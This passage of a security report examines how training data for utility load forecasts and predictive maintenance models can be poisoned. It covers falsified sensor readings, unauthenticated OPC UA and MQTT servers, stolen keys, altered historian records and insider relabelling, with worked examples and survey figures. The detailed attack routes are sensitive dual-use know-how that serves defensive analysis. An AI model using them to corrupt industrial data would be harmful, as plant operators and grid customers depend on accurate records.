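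The utility's large training set makes poisoning harder. In the 2020 experiments on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data. For SWaT, the retraining data was only ten times as long as the attack. A load forecaster that trains on three years of data would probably take much longer to poison through one meter, unless the retraining gives recent data extra weight.

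The effect of a false reading also depends on which part of a training example the sensor supplies. The export meter affects both inputs and targets, but a vibration sensor on a pump usually supplies only inputs to a maintenance model, because failure dates come from repair records. An attacker who controls that sensor could still weaken the link between vibration and failure in the data, but couldn't add or remove a recorded failure.

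No published experiment, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have poisoned a retrained forecasting or maintenance model through a physical sensor while the plant reacts and related sensors have to agree. The nearest work on forecasting is *Mind the Intention* (2026), which plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input pattern) in models that help run local electricity grids. It assumes that the attacker has already compromised energy devices or the data pipeline. Altering three of the seven input variables achieved the full effect.

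Other studies leave out the sensor or the training stage. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests load forecasts trained on falsified history, but creates the false data by raising or lowering randomly chosen load values. The predictive maintenance attacks that *ConfGuard* (2026) reviews falsify the inputs to an already trained model that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) proposes a defence against falsified sensor readings, but the defence needs clean training data, and the paper leaves attacks on that data to future work.

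In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data and found that random noise in the sensor values did little harm. They caution that this doesn't show that the detectors can withstand sensor errors that are biased, persistent, coordinated or physically consistent, which are the kinds a capable attacker would choose.

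## Can false readings enter through gateways and data APIs?

A correct reading of 200 MW from the export meter passes through several machines before the historian stores it. Someone who can write to one of those machines, or to the connection between two of them, can falsify the reading without going near the meter. Checking who sent each message and protecting it in transit can guard against this. Modern equipment usually offers both protections, but owners often leave them off.

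### How readings travel

Many older protocols (agreed formats in which machines exchange messages) have neither protection. Umbelino (2026) explains in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* that Modbus, the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors, lets any device on the network read or write a controller's data. DNP3, common in North American electricity and water systems, has a secure version, but most utilities still run it without authentication. Without authentication, someone on the network can send a message that appears to come from another device.

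OPC UA, a newer standard from 2008, has security built in. An OPC UA server often runs on a controller or gateway and offers sensor readings and settings as a list of named values. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) describes how a client, such as a historian's collector, connects. The client asks for the connection options and receives them with the server's certificate, a digital document that identifies the server. The client then picks a security mode. "Sign" adds a signature to each message so that the receiver can detect changes, "SignAndEncrypt" also hides the content, and "None" does neither. The client then logs in with a password, certificate or token, unless the server allows anonymous users. The owner can set separate read and write permissions for each value.

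The security mode and the login are separate settings. In mode None, someone on the network path can change a reading from 200 MW to 150 MW even if the server requires a password. A server that encrypts every message can still let strangers connect if it allows anonymous access. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 71 servers that required secure messages but accepted anonymous users. Some owners choose unencrypted modes for speed or compatibility, according to *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026).

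MQTT works more like a mailing list. A device publishes each reading to a central server, called a broker, under a topic such as "substation 4, export". The broker forwards the reading to every program that subscribes to the topic. Subscribers see the topic and the content, but not which device published them. Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* that brokers don't require a login by default. Without TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, passwords cross the network as plain text, and someone who intercepts a message can alter it or resend it later.

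A web API is a set of web addresses through which programs send and request data. The sender attaches a key or token, and TLS protects the connection. The server must also check that the key or token gives access to the device named in the request. Without that check, one customer may be able to send or request data for another customer's device.

Equipment manufacturers combine these methods in their clouds. Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a security study of solar equipment, describes how measurements leave the inverter, which converts the panels' current for the grid. A small communication dongle sends them to the manufacturer's cloud, often by MQTT, and owners see them in an app. A utility might use this data to estimate how much rooftop solar reduces the load on its grid. Home systems generate around 5 to 15 kW, so falsifying 50 MW would take about 5,000 systems of 10 kW each. Attacking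 them house by house would be impractical, but a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud could expose all of them at once.

### When anyone may write

The simplest weakness is a server that accepts data from anyone. On an open OPC UA server, an attacker could change the value that the collector reads next, though the controller may soon overwrite it with the true one. On an open MQTT broker, an attacker could publish false readings to the export meter's topic. The historian would then receive a mixture of true and false values unless the attacker also stopped the real meter from publishing.

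To estimate how common open servers are, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned every IPv4 address (the older, still common kind of internet address) each week from February to August 2020. Their last scan found 1,114 OPC UA servers, not counting those that only list other servers. They judged 92% to be badly configured in some way, and 24% offered only the security mode None.

The researchers could enter 493 of the servers without a login. A third of these let anonymous users write to more than 10% of the listed values. One writable value had a name that suggested it was the fill level of a container. The researchers read the permissions but wrote nothing, so the scan doesn't show whether a false value would have reached a database.

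Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* reports newer scans by the security company Bitsight. Of the 11,206 devices that reported their security modes, 80% supported the mode "None" and 29% supported only that mode. Among the devices open to anonymous users, 61% reported that their audit log was off and only 5% that it was on. After an attack on a device with no audit log running, investigators might have no record of who had connected.

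For MQTT, *Missed Opportunities* (2022) reports scans from July 2021, and Censys' *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem* gives a count from around January 2026.

| Source | Date and method | Systems found | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | August 2020, one scan of all IPv4 addresses | 1,114 OPC UA servers | 44% |
| Pinto | June 2024 to June 2025, repeated internet scans | 14,220 OPC UA devices | 52% |
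| *Missed Opportunities* | July 2021, scans of all IPv4 addresses | 312,323 MQTT brokers | 82% |
| Censys | Around January 2026, internet scan | Over 650,000 MQTT hosts | About 74% |

These totals don't show a trend. Pinto's total covers a whole year, and Umbelino warns that yearly counts can overstate how many devices are exposed at one time, because the devices' internet addresses change often. Some of Pinto's devices may also be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

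The MQTT figures are even less informative about industry, since many household and consumer devices use the protocol. About two-thirds of the hosts Censys found were in South Korea. Censys received messages from 28,595 hosts, and many of the messages contained harmless data such as weather readings and wireless statistics. Censys also cautions that a broker that lets strangers read messages may not let them publish, and nobody has counted how many would accept a false reading.

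Estimates of how many messaging servers use encryption differ widely. *Missed Opportunities* found TLS on 12% of MQTT brokers in 2021. Tagliaro and colleagues, using July 2022 data from the search engine Shodan, found it on 0.16% of servers for MQTT and XMPP, another messaging protocol. The two studies sampled servers differently, which may explain much of the gap.

### When a key is stolen or shared

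Anyone with a valid key can send false readings that pass the authenticity checks. Because the log lists the genuine device as the source, investigators may start by replacing a working meter. A thief with one key can falsify one series in the training set if each device has its own key, but could falsify thousands if a whole fleet shares it.

Dahlmanns and colleagues found that 385 OPC UA servers shared one manufacturer's certificate. Anyone who extracted the matching private key from one device could impersonate the others and send false readings to a collector. The manufacturer sent its customers security information in June 2020, but copies of the certificate kept appearing, and the weekly count rose from 263 devices in February to 387 in August.

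Forescout found that Sungrow, one of the largest inverter manufacturers, had built shared login details into its Android app and its dongle's software. Anyone who extracted the login details from the app could read measurements from other people's devices, and those in the dongle let outsiders send commands to inverters. Sungrow has since fixed both problems.

Outsiders can sometimes work out or create the credentials they need. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes APsystems inverters whose permanent keys were predictable because they came from sequential serial numbers. Researchers found about 100,000 vulnerable devices online. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) reports that Solarman, a platform that collects inverter data, had a flaw that let attackers generate access tokens for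 any account.

Criminals and activists also steal individual logins. In September 2024, according to Forescout, a hacktivist group used stolen credentials to log in to the solar monitoring accounts of 22 customers of a Lithuanian energy company, including two hospitals. The remedy for all these cases is to give each device its own unpredictable key, which the owner can cancel if it leaks.

### When one device may write for another

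A server can identify a sender correctly and still let it write data that belongs to someone else. The owner of one home inverter might then be able to falsify the reported output of every inverter on the same cloud service. If an MQTT broker has no permissions for each topic, someone with a temperature sensor's key could publish readings as the export meter.

Forescout found that permission checks were missing in the cloud of Growatt, another inverter manufacturer. Outsiders could look up other people's devices, rename them and take over accounts. CISA's advisory *Growatt Cloud Applications* classes several of the flaws as "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", meaning the server relied on an identifier that the user could change. Growatt had fixed the flaws by March 2025.

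The clearest demonstration of false readings comes from *Silent Subversion* (2026), in which researchers added a rogue component to a laboratory model of a satellite. The component connected to the internal message bus, a channel that all the satellite's components share. It switched off the real star tracker, which works out which way the satellite is pointing, and published invented readings under the tracker's message number. The ground software accepted these readings as genuine. They had the right format and arrived once a second, as usual.

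To prevent this, the server has to check every message against a list of the devices its sender may report for. The historian should also record which key was used to send each reading, because the topic or device name alone doesn't prove where the reading came from.

### True numbers with false context

A training example also depends on when a reading was taken, what unit it is in, which device took it and whether the equipment was working. OPC UA can send each value with a source timestamp, a server timestamp and a quality flag of good, uncertain or bad. Someone can falsify this context without changing the number, so a range check won't detect it.

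Suppose the zone generates a steady 1,000 MW, and someone shifts the export meter's timestamps so that every reading appears one hour late. The utility then subtracts the previous hour's exports from the current hour's generation:

$$G_t - E_{t-1} = L_t + (E_t - E_{t-1})$$

Here $G_t$ is generation, $E_t$ is exports and $L_t$ is the true load in hour $t$. The error in each hour is the change in exports since the hour before.

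| Time | True exports (MW) | Recorded exports (MW) | True load (MW) | Recorded load (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 PM | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 4 PM | 150 | 200 | 850 | 800 | −50 |
| 5 PM | 100 | 150 | 900 | 850 | −50 |
| 6 PM | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 7 PM | 150 | 100 | 850 | 900 | +50 |
| 8 PM | 200 | 150 | 800 | 850 | +50 |
| 9 PM | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The errors cancel, so the day's total is correct, and the peak is still 900 MW. This day wouldn't mislead a model of daily peaks, like Dominion's, but an hourly model would learn that the evening rise comes an hour later than it does. If every training day had the shift, the forecast for 4 PM could be about 50 MW too low, and the utility might start a generator too late. If only 90 days in a three-year training set had the shift, a model that learned the average daily pattern would make its 4 PM forecast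 about 4 MW too low (50 × 90/1,095).

A server that confuses local time with universal time, or misses a clock change, can cause the same shift by accident. Recording when each reading arrives helps, because a reading stamped 4 PM should not arrive at 3 PM. If the delay happens before the gateway adds the timestamp, arrival times look normal. The neighbouring utility's meter at the other end of the line would still show every change an hour earlier. (Late arrivals can also put values into the record for times already past, a problem that belongs mainly to the historian.)

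Units and device names often change where a gateway translates between protocols. *Cloud-Based Interoperability in Residential Energy Systems* (2025) describes a laboratory system in which the gateway read numbered registers in an inverter and converted them into named fields for power and voltage. If someone altered such a mapping, correct numbers would arrive under the wrong names. Swapping the names of two similar meters is much harder to notice than mistaking watts for kilowatts, which is easy to spot because it multiplies every value by a thousand.

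A false quality flag can remove true readings from the training set, because many cleaning scripts drop values marked bad. Suppose load rises by 20 MW per degree until the temperature is 10 °C above average, and by 30 MW per degree beyond that. If someone marks the readings from all the hotter hours as bad, a straight-line model fitted to the remaining data will forecast 20 MW too low on a day 12 °C above average. Someone can also mark a frozen sensor's readings as good, which keeps the faulty values in the training set.

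Attackers can create gaps in the data without altering any readings. Forescout reports that in March 2019, attackers made a firewall restart repeatedly for 12 hours, and a US company lost visibility of 500 MW of wind and solar generation. The plants kept running, and it remains unclear whether anyone meant to attack the grid. If a cleaning script filled such gaps with zeros, the model would be trained on data falsely showing that generation had stopped.

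### From false messages to a trained model

Research on solar equipment has focused on control, because switching many inverters at once could endanger the grid immediately. In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) searched two single-day snapshots of Censys data and used a trained classifier to pick out solar equipment. They identified 66,379 systems reachable from the internet, at least 11,826 of them with known flaws. In a simulation of the grid on Oahu, Hawaii, an attacker who controlled 41.1 MW of exposed inverters could push the voltage more than 10% too low at 18 of 37 points. In December 2025, attackers disrupted renewable energy systems in Poland by exploiting devices reachable online.

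| Work | What the researchers showed | Did a receiver accept false readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues, OPC UA | Strangers had permission to write values | Not tested |
| Forescout, solar clouds | Data theft, account takeover and control of inverters | Not shown |
| heise's *APsystems*, on the predictable keys | Replacement of an inverter's software | Not shown |
| Raymaker and colleagues, exposed solar systems | Simulated grid damage through control | Not tested |
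| *Silent Subversion*, satellite | Replacement of a sensor's messages | Yes, in a laboratory |

An attacker who controls inverters can still cause false training data. Replacement software could make an inverter report any output the attacker chose. The attacker could also turn down thousands of inverters on every hot afternoon, forcing the grid to supply more power. The utility's meters would record the higher load correctly, as with the factory that changes its real consumption.

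None of these studies went on to train a model on false data. In *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* (2025), the magazine Control Design asked Thomas Kuckhoff, a product manager at the automation company Omron, about manipulated sensor feeds that could teach a model that defective parts are normal. He answered that most problems come from accidents such as dirty sensors and damaged cables. He recommended encryption, signatures and close monitoring of trends, which can catch both accidents and manipulation.

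Researchers have demonstrated the two parts of such an attack separately. In the satellite experiment, researchers got invented readings accepted, and Kravchik and colleagues poisoned detectors with readings they altered in datasets and simulations. An attacker would have to do both to poison the load forecast through a gateway.

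## Can the stored record in a historian be altered?

Someone who can write to the historian could change three summers of stored data in one session, after the true readings have passed every check on the way there. Falsifying a meter or a gateway affects only the readings that arrive from then on, so distorting the same amount of data that way would take three summers. Changing the stored record requires an account with write access, a flaw in the historian's software, or access to one of its copies.

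### How a historian keeps and serves data

Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, explain that a historian can record controllers' commands and operators' changes as well as measurements. Staff use these records to review past operations and to check whether anyone has changed the process.

GE Vernova's *Proficy Historian Secure Deployment Guide* (2024), a newer edition of the General Electric guide, rules out direct connections between the plant and corporate networks in either direction, so a historian often sits in the buffer zone between them. That position also attracts intruders. Claroty, an industrial security company, warns that they can use a historian to get from the office network into the plant.

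Keeping every reading for decades would take a lot of space, so historians usually compress the data by dropping readings that add little. An engineer sets a tolerance for each tag, such as 2 MW. If all the readings between two points lie within 2 MW of the straight line joining them, the historian can keep just those two points. When a program later requests a value in between, the historian interpolates it, which means calculating it from the line. An hourly training set may therefore contain many interpolated values that the historian never stored.

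Interpolation can also spread a false value. Suppose exports stay at 200 MW from noon to 6 PM, and the historian keeps only the readings at those two times. Someone then adds one false reading of 140 MW at 3 PM.

| Time | Exports before the change (MW) | Exports after it (MW) | Error in calculated load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 PM | 200 | 180 | +20 |
| 2 PM | 200 | 160 | +40 |
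| 3 PM | 200 | 140 | +60 |
| 4 PM | 200 | 160 | +40 |
| 5 PM | 200 | 180 | +20 |
| 6 PM | 200 | 200 | 0 |

One added record changes five hourly values. If the historian had stored a reading every hour, the same addition would have changed only the value at 3 PM.

The tolerance is another weak point. If someone raises it from 2 MW to 50 MW, the historian can stop recording brief peaks that rise 40 MW above the line, even though nobody has edited a reading. A model of daily peaks, like Dominion's, would then learn peaks that are too low.

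### Six ways to change the record

All of the following changes have ordinary uses, so a suspicious one can look like maintenance.

The simplest way to alter a historian's stored record is by manual correction. After a meter fails, an engineer may replace its readings with estimates. Anyone with the same editing rights can replace good readings with false ones, and staff who have those rights for their jobs can do so without breaking in.

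Backfill means writing values for past times, as collectors routinely do after losing a connection. False backfill is hardest to spot when it fills a real gap, because there is no earlier value to compare it with.

Some tags hold calculated values, such as the utility's zone load, which equals generation minus exports. If someone changes the formula to subtract only 90% of exports, an hour with 1,000 MW of generation and 200 MW of exports gets a load of 820 MW instead of 800 MW. After that single edit, recalculating three years of history would rewrite about 26,000 hourly loads, but every meter's own tag would still be correct. Recalculation also happens in normal operation. GE Vernova describes collectors that regenerate calculated values after an outage and send them to the historian.

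Engineers rename tags when they replace or reorganise equipment. If someone swaps the names of two export meters in the same zone, the zone's calculated load stays the same because the utility subtracts both readings. But if the meters are in different zones and read 200 MW and 50 MW, the swap makes one zone's calculated load 150 MW too high and the other's 150 MW too low. If the stored history moves with the names, past load figures will be wrong too.

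The last two ways leave the original record unchanged. Someone can change the business network's copy of the historian, or the file that the scheduled job exports from it. Ozbek and colleagues point out that mistakes at this stage can also contaminate training data, for example when staff merge exports carelessly or misalign event times.

| Change | Ordinary reason for it | Where it may leave a trace |
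|---|---|---|
| Manual correction | A meter failed | The historian's messages, if the account is audited |
| Backfill | A collector lost its connection | The historian's messages, if the account is audited |
| Recalculated tag | The old formula was wrong | A log of settings, if the owner keeps one; the meters' own tags |
| Renamed tag | New equipment | A log of settings, if the owner keeps one |
| Altered copy | Repairs to the copy | The copy's own log; differences from the original |
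| Altered export | An analyst cleaned the file | The log of the file store or cloud service; nothing in the historian |

Many entries in this table are conditional because the owner decides how much to log, for instance by making an account an audited or an unaudited writer. Owners may leave collectors unaudited because a single tag read every four seconds would produce 21,600 audit messages a day, making the few that matter hard to find. An intruder who takes over an unaudited collector's account could backfill false values without leaving an audit message.

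GE Vernova also offers an optional feature that requires a signature and password for each change to data or settings. It is available to companies under US drug regulations and to anyone else who wants it. Owners can also limit who may write to a particular tag, which overrides most of a user's general rights. The utility could use this limit to protect its load and export tags. A setting called strict authentication, on by default since version 5.5, requires proof of identity from users and collectors. Some owners turn it off so that older programs can still connect. GE Vernova advises against this because anyone who can reach the historian over the network could then alter its data.

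### Why this entry point reaches furthest

A large training set makes it slow to poison a load forecast through one meter, but it gives little protection against someone who can edit the whole set. In the earlier example, a utility fitted a line to 1,000 hours from one summer, and false readings 100 MW too high in the 20 hottest hours raised its slope by 0.97 MW per degree. Suppose the utility now trains on three such summers, or 3,000 hours. An attacker who controls the export meter for one summer can falsify 20 of the hottest hours:

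$$\Delta b = \frac{100 \times 242}{3{,}000 \times 5^2} \approx 0.32 \text{ MW per degree}$$

An attacker with access to the historian can falsify the records for the 20 hottest hours of every summer without waiting for hot weather. This triples the numerator and again raises the slope by 0.97. On a day 12 °C above average, the forecast is then about 14 MW too high instead of 4.5 MW.

Editing last year's data doesn't disrupt the plant, because controllers act on live readings. The control room's screens also stay correct. The load forecasts change only after the next retraining, and engineers may then suspect the new model before they suspect old data that nobody has questioned.

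Replacing that model won't help if the new one trains on the same record. Any other model that uses the altered tags can inherit the error, so one edit might affect the daily load forecast, the schedule for maintenance outages and the plans for new equipment. Physical checks also help less here, because someone who can write to every tag can make the tags agree with each other, though not with the neighbouring utility's records.

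A backup helps only if it was made before the change. Proficy can save its latest archive every hour, but after an edit the next hourly copy will contain the false values too. GE Vernova warns that a redundant server is typically less useful against a cyberattack than against a breakdown, because the same attack can work on both servers.

An intruder with read-only access to the historian cannot poison anything through it, but can learn a lot about the plant. Cary and Cebul recommend protecting historians because attackers could use the contents to train their own models of an industrial process. In the chemical plant experiments, Kravchik and colleagues needed such models to poison a detector without shutting down the plant too early.

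### Claroty's laboratory test

Researchers have shown that an outsider can change a historian's records. In work made public in 2023, Claroty's team installed GE Proficy Historian in a laboratory network that imitated a pharmaceutical factory, where a historian would store data such as the temperature of each batch. They found five flaws and combined some of them to get past the login, take control of the server and modify its records.

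CISA's advisory *GE Digital Proficy Historian* rates the login flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could easily exploit the flaws it describes over a network, and they affected version 7.0 and later. The manufacturer fixed them in Proficy Historian 2023 and issued updates for the older affected versions. CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting them when it published the advisory.

The test matters for training data because it bypassed the permissions described above. Limits on who may write to a tag don't stop someone who controls the server, and that person may also be able to delete the log. A log kept on another machine would be better evidence. However, Claroty aimed to alter the factory's history and did not train a model on the altered data.

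Owners who delay updates stay exposed to known flaws. In its sample schedule, GE Vernova suggests monthly updates for historians on the corporate network or in the buffer zone, and quarterly updates for those inside the plant. A forecasting team that reads from the plant's own historian might therefore depend on a server that last had a security update three months ago.

### Attack records in a detector's training data

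Ozbek and colleagues compared eleven attack detectors in August 2026 and found that how much damage a contaminated record does depends heavily on the model. Each detector trained on a fixed set of SWaT data that was supposed to show only normal operation, and a plant might prepare a similar set from its historian. The detectors in Kravchik's experiments, by contrast, kept retraining on live data.

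The researchers contaminated that set in three ways:

- They added attack records chosen at random and treated them as normal.
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- They added mild random noise to some of the normal records.

The added attack records simulate a bad export, in which someone mislabels the period of an attack. The noise simulates changes to values already in the historian. The amount of poisoning ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. The full set held about 277,000 normal records, so 1% was almost 2,800.

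To score the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues mainly used F1, which falls when a detector misses attacks and also when it raises false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{attacks caught}}{2 \times \text{attacks caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{attacks missed}}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 attack records. A detector that catches 80 and raises 10 false alarms scores 160/190, or 0.84. If it catches only 30, with the same 10 false alarms, it scores 60/140, or 0.43.

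When random attack records made up 1% of the training set, the score of the local outlier factor (LOF) detector fell from 0.876 to about 0.40. The scores of two other detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours fell further, one of them from 0.874 to 0.305. The score of a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) never fell by more than 0.045 under any kind or amount of contamination tested.

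| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attacks missed with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The likely reason is how each method represents normal operation. LOF measures how crowded the training data is around a new reading. If that data contains a few attack records, similar attacks have close neighbours and no longer look isolated. PCA summarises the whole training set in a few patterns of signals that rise and fall together, then measures how badly those patterns reproduce a new reading. A small share of attack records barely changes the patterns.

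The stable detectors still miss many attacks. The isolation forest did not get worse under contamination, but it already missed 42% of attacks, and PCA missed 31%. PCA is also vulnerable to someone who plans the contamination. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers distorted PCA detectors by shifting what they had learned as normal.

In small amounts, the attack records closest to normal usually did less harm than random ones, perhaps because they covered fewer types of attack. But at 10%, they badly damaged LOF and the other two neighbour-based detectors. The noise did little harm, but it was very mild. Its typical size was 15% of a signal's standard deviation, so a tank level that usually varies by 20 cm would be off by about 3 cm, and only in the selected records.

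The researchers list other limits. They used data from one plant, tuned some detectors more than others, and did not search for the most damaging records. They also kept the data for setting alarm thresholds and for the final test clean. In a real plant, both might come from the same altered historian, which could make the results worse or hide the damage. Dividing the records at random, as they did for most detectors, may have exaggerated the harm, because an attack record in the training set could come from the second just before one in the test set. Such near-duplicates would do the most harm to detectors that look for close neighbours.

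### Corrupting the load history

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) corrupted load history from a 2012 forecasting competition by multiplying randomly chosen values by random factors. They then trained four types of model on it to forecast a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors when it fits, held up best, closely followed by ordinary linear regression. A fuzzy-logic method did worst. All four failed once the changes became large.

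A follow-up study, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), used the same competition data. Luo, Hong and colleagues raised 40% to 90% of the hourly loads from 2005 and 2006 by an average of 25%, 50% or 75%. Individual changes varied widely, and some lowered the load. The researchers then trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered loads from 2007. The table shows the average forecast error, as a percentage of the true load, for three of the five models.

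| Hours altered | Average increase | Ordinary regression | Regression on absolute errors | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 25% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 75% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 50% | 32.5% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 64.2% | 64.4% | 63.0% |

Ordinary regression does badly because it fits averages. If 40% of hours are 75% too high, the average load is 30% too high, and the model's error comes out at 27.5%. Regression on absolute errors follows the median instead. Suppose five similar hours all had a true load of 800 MW, and someone changes two of them to 1,200. The average becomes 960 MW, but the median is still 800. If someone changes three, the median jumps to 1,200. (In the experiment the limit was less sharp, because the false values were scattered.)

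The weighted model starts with a regression on absolute errors and measures how far each record lies from the fitted forecast. It then gives each record a weight

$$\beta_i = e^{-|u_i|}, \qquad u_i = \frac{\gamma_i - \tilde{\gamma}}{m}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the size of record $i$'s error, $\tilde{\gamma}$ is the median error, and $m$ is the median distance of the errors from $\tilde{\gamma}$. If the median error is 40 MW and $m$ is 25 MW, a record with an error of 100 MW has a $u_i$ of 2.4 and a weight of 0.09, so it has little influence on the final model.

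Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some unaltered records may also get low weights. If a real heat wave pushed the load 100 MW above the first fit, those hours would get the same weight of 0.09, and the model would learn little from the days when forecasts matter most.

These experiments are stress tests more than realistic attacks. An average change of 50% would move an 800 MW load by 400 MW, and a utility would probably notice changes that large in 40% of its hours. Jiao, Tang and colleagues also tried a smoother pattern in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, in which the false load climbs steadily away from the true one and then returns. The single false reading at 3 PM produced a similar shape through interpolation. Their remedy reduces the influence of the records with the largest errors, which make up a fixed percentage of the total.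 It outperformed an older robust method when the attack made large changes to many records, but someone has to choose the percentage in advance without knowing how many records are false.

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, came closer to simulating a capable attacker. They used an automatic search to choose the false data. For linear regression, they derived a formula that estimates the new model after each round of changes, so the search didn't have to retrain it every time. They then adapted the results to other models, including neural networks. The poisoned data corrupted the forecasts even though an outlier detector was in place to catch it. According to a review by Agah and colleagues, the attack worked whether it changed the load history, the temperature history or both.

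Later work has not always used the harder test. In 2025, *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* still relied on random changes to the load data. It also used a standard regression model that Tao Hong, a co-author of the 2018 study, had developed years earlier. Increases in load represent an attack that makes a utility buy too much power, and decreases represent one that leaves it short and risks brownouts.

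Robust training on the load history also doesn't protect the model's other inputs. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a broad review of the field, that an attacker can falsify related data without changing the series that the model predicts. A utility that checks every stored load against its meters could still train its model on false temperatures.

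## What can an insider do to training data?

An insider is anyone who has access to a company's systems for work, including staff, contractors and equipment vendors. An insider may already have permission to change a historian's records, while an outsider would have to steal a login or find a flaw in the software. The table shows what people in seven common roles can usually change as part of their jobs, though companies divide the work differently.

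| Role | What they may change | A change that could mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Equipment settings, hand-entered readings, shift notes | Noting a breakdown as a planned stop |
| Instrument technician | Calibration, inspection readings, repair records | Entering the wrong failure code |
| Control engineer | Controller settings, conversion factors, formulas for calculated tags | Subtracting only part of a zone's exports |
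| Historian administrator | Stored values, tag names, write rights, log settings | Backfilling several summers at once |
| Data engineer | Exports and cleaning scripts | Deleting unusual but genuine readings |
| Model developer | Labels, training period, test data | Leaving out a difficult year |
| Contractor or vendor with remote access | Whatever the contract covers | Any of the above |

People near the top of the table usually affect a few machines, while a data engineer can affect every row of the training set. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security institute, adds AI agents to the list of insiders. Companies have begun to give agents continuous access to internal data, so someone who took over an agent could filter or alter the data it collects.

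### Changing the rules instead of the readings

An insider's false correction comes from an authorized account, during working hours, through the usual software. If engineers at the example utility make 500 manual corrections a year, five false ones won't stand out by their number or source.

Insiders may also know which checks are in use, unlike the simulated attacker in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' experiments. A data engineer who wrote the range check knows its exact limit, and probably also knows when the model retrains and which tags nobody compares with a second meter.

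Data engineers and developers can also change which readings the model learns from, without altering any of them. Suppose that on days 12 °C above average, the utility's afternoon load is 1,000, 1,040 or 1,080 MW, equally often, depending on humidity. The model has no humidity data, so it learns to forecast the average, 1,040 MW. Someone then adds a selection rule that rejects every load above 1,050 MW as a meter error. The remaining loads average 1,020 MW, so a model trained on them forecasts 20 MW too low on average for such days. On the most humid days, its forecast is 60 MW too low instead of 40 MW.

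Checking the remaining readings won't reveal the deletion, because they are all genuine. Testing the model won't reveal it either if the same script prepares the test data, since the highest loads are missing there too. If the script lowers the high values to 1,050 MW instead of deleting them, the average is 1,030 MW and the damage is half as large.

Hershkovitz points out that someone who controls a cleaning script can add false records that survive later checks. Cleaning often puts data on a common scale or compresses it, which tends to hide the traces. The rule in the example could also be an honest mistake by an engineer who thought 1,050 MW was a sensible limit.

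### Labels from the repair shop

To train a predictive maintenance model, developers need to know which machines failed. Sensors usually don't record that, so developers often get it from the work orders that technicians fill in for each repair. A work order might give the machine, the date and a code such as "bearing failure" or "planned replacement". A script then labels each old sensor record "failing" if a failure code follows within 30 days, and "healthy" otherwise.

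This method assumes a machine is healthy if no failure is recorded. If a technician replaces a broken bearing and never files the work order, the model learns that the vibration before the breakdown was harmless. A work order with the wrong code has the same effect. One filed under the wrong pump number does more damage, because it hides the real failure and records a false one on a healthy machine. A work order dated two months late can link the failure to readings taken after the pump was repaired.

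A small count shows how few false entries it takes. Suppose a plant has 200 pumps and keeps one sensor record per pump per month for five years, which makes 12,000 records. Only 20 of them came just before a failure. Strong vibration appears in 25 records, and 15 of those preceded a failure. A simple model estimates the risk for a vibrating pump as

$$\frac{15}{25} = 60\%$$

The plant inspects any pump with a risk above 50%, so it inspects every pump that vibrates strongly. Now someone enters three of the 15 failures as planned replacements:

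$$\frac{12}{25} = 48\%$$

Three wrong labels out of 12,000, or 0.025%, are enough to make the plant stop inspecting vibrating pumps. If three labels were flipped at random, there would be less than a 1% chance of changing even one of the 25 vibration records.

Such a change barely affects ordinary accuracy scores. A model that classifies every pump as healthy is right for 11,980 of the 12,000 records, or 99.8%. If the test labels come from the same work orders, a disguised failure that the model misses also counts as a correct prediction.

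The plant can make this attack harder by inspecting equipment at a lower predicted risk of failure. With a threshold of 20%, an insider would have to disguise 10 of the 15 failures, but the plant would also pay for more unnecessary inspections.

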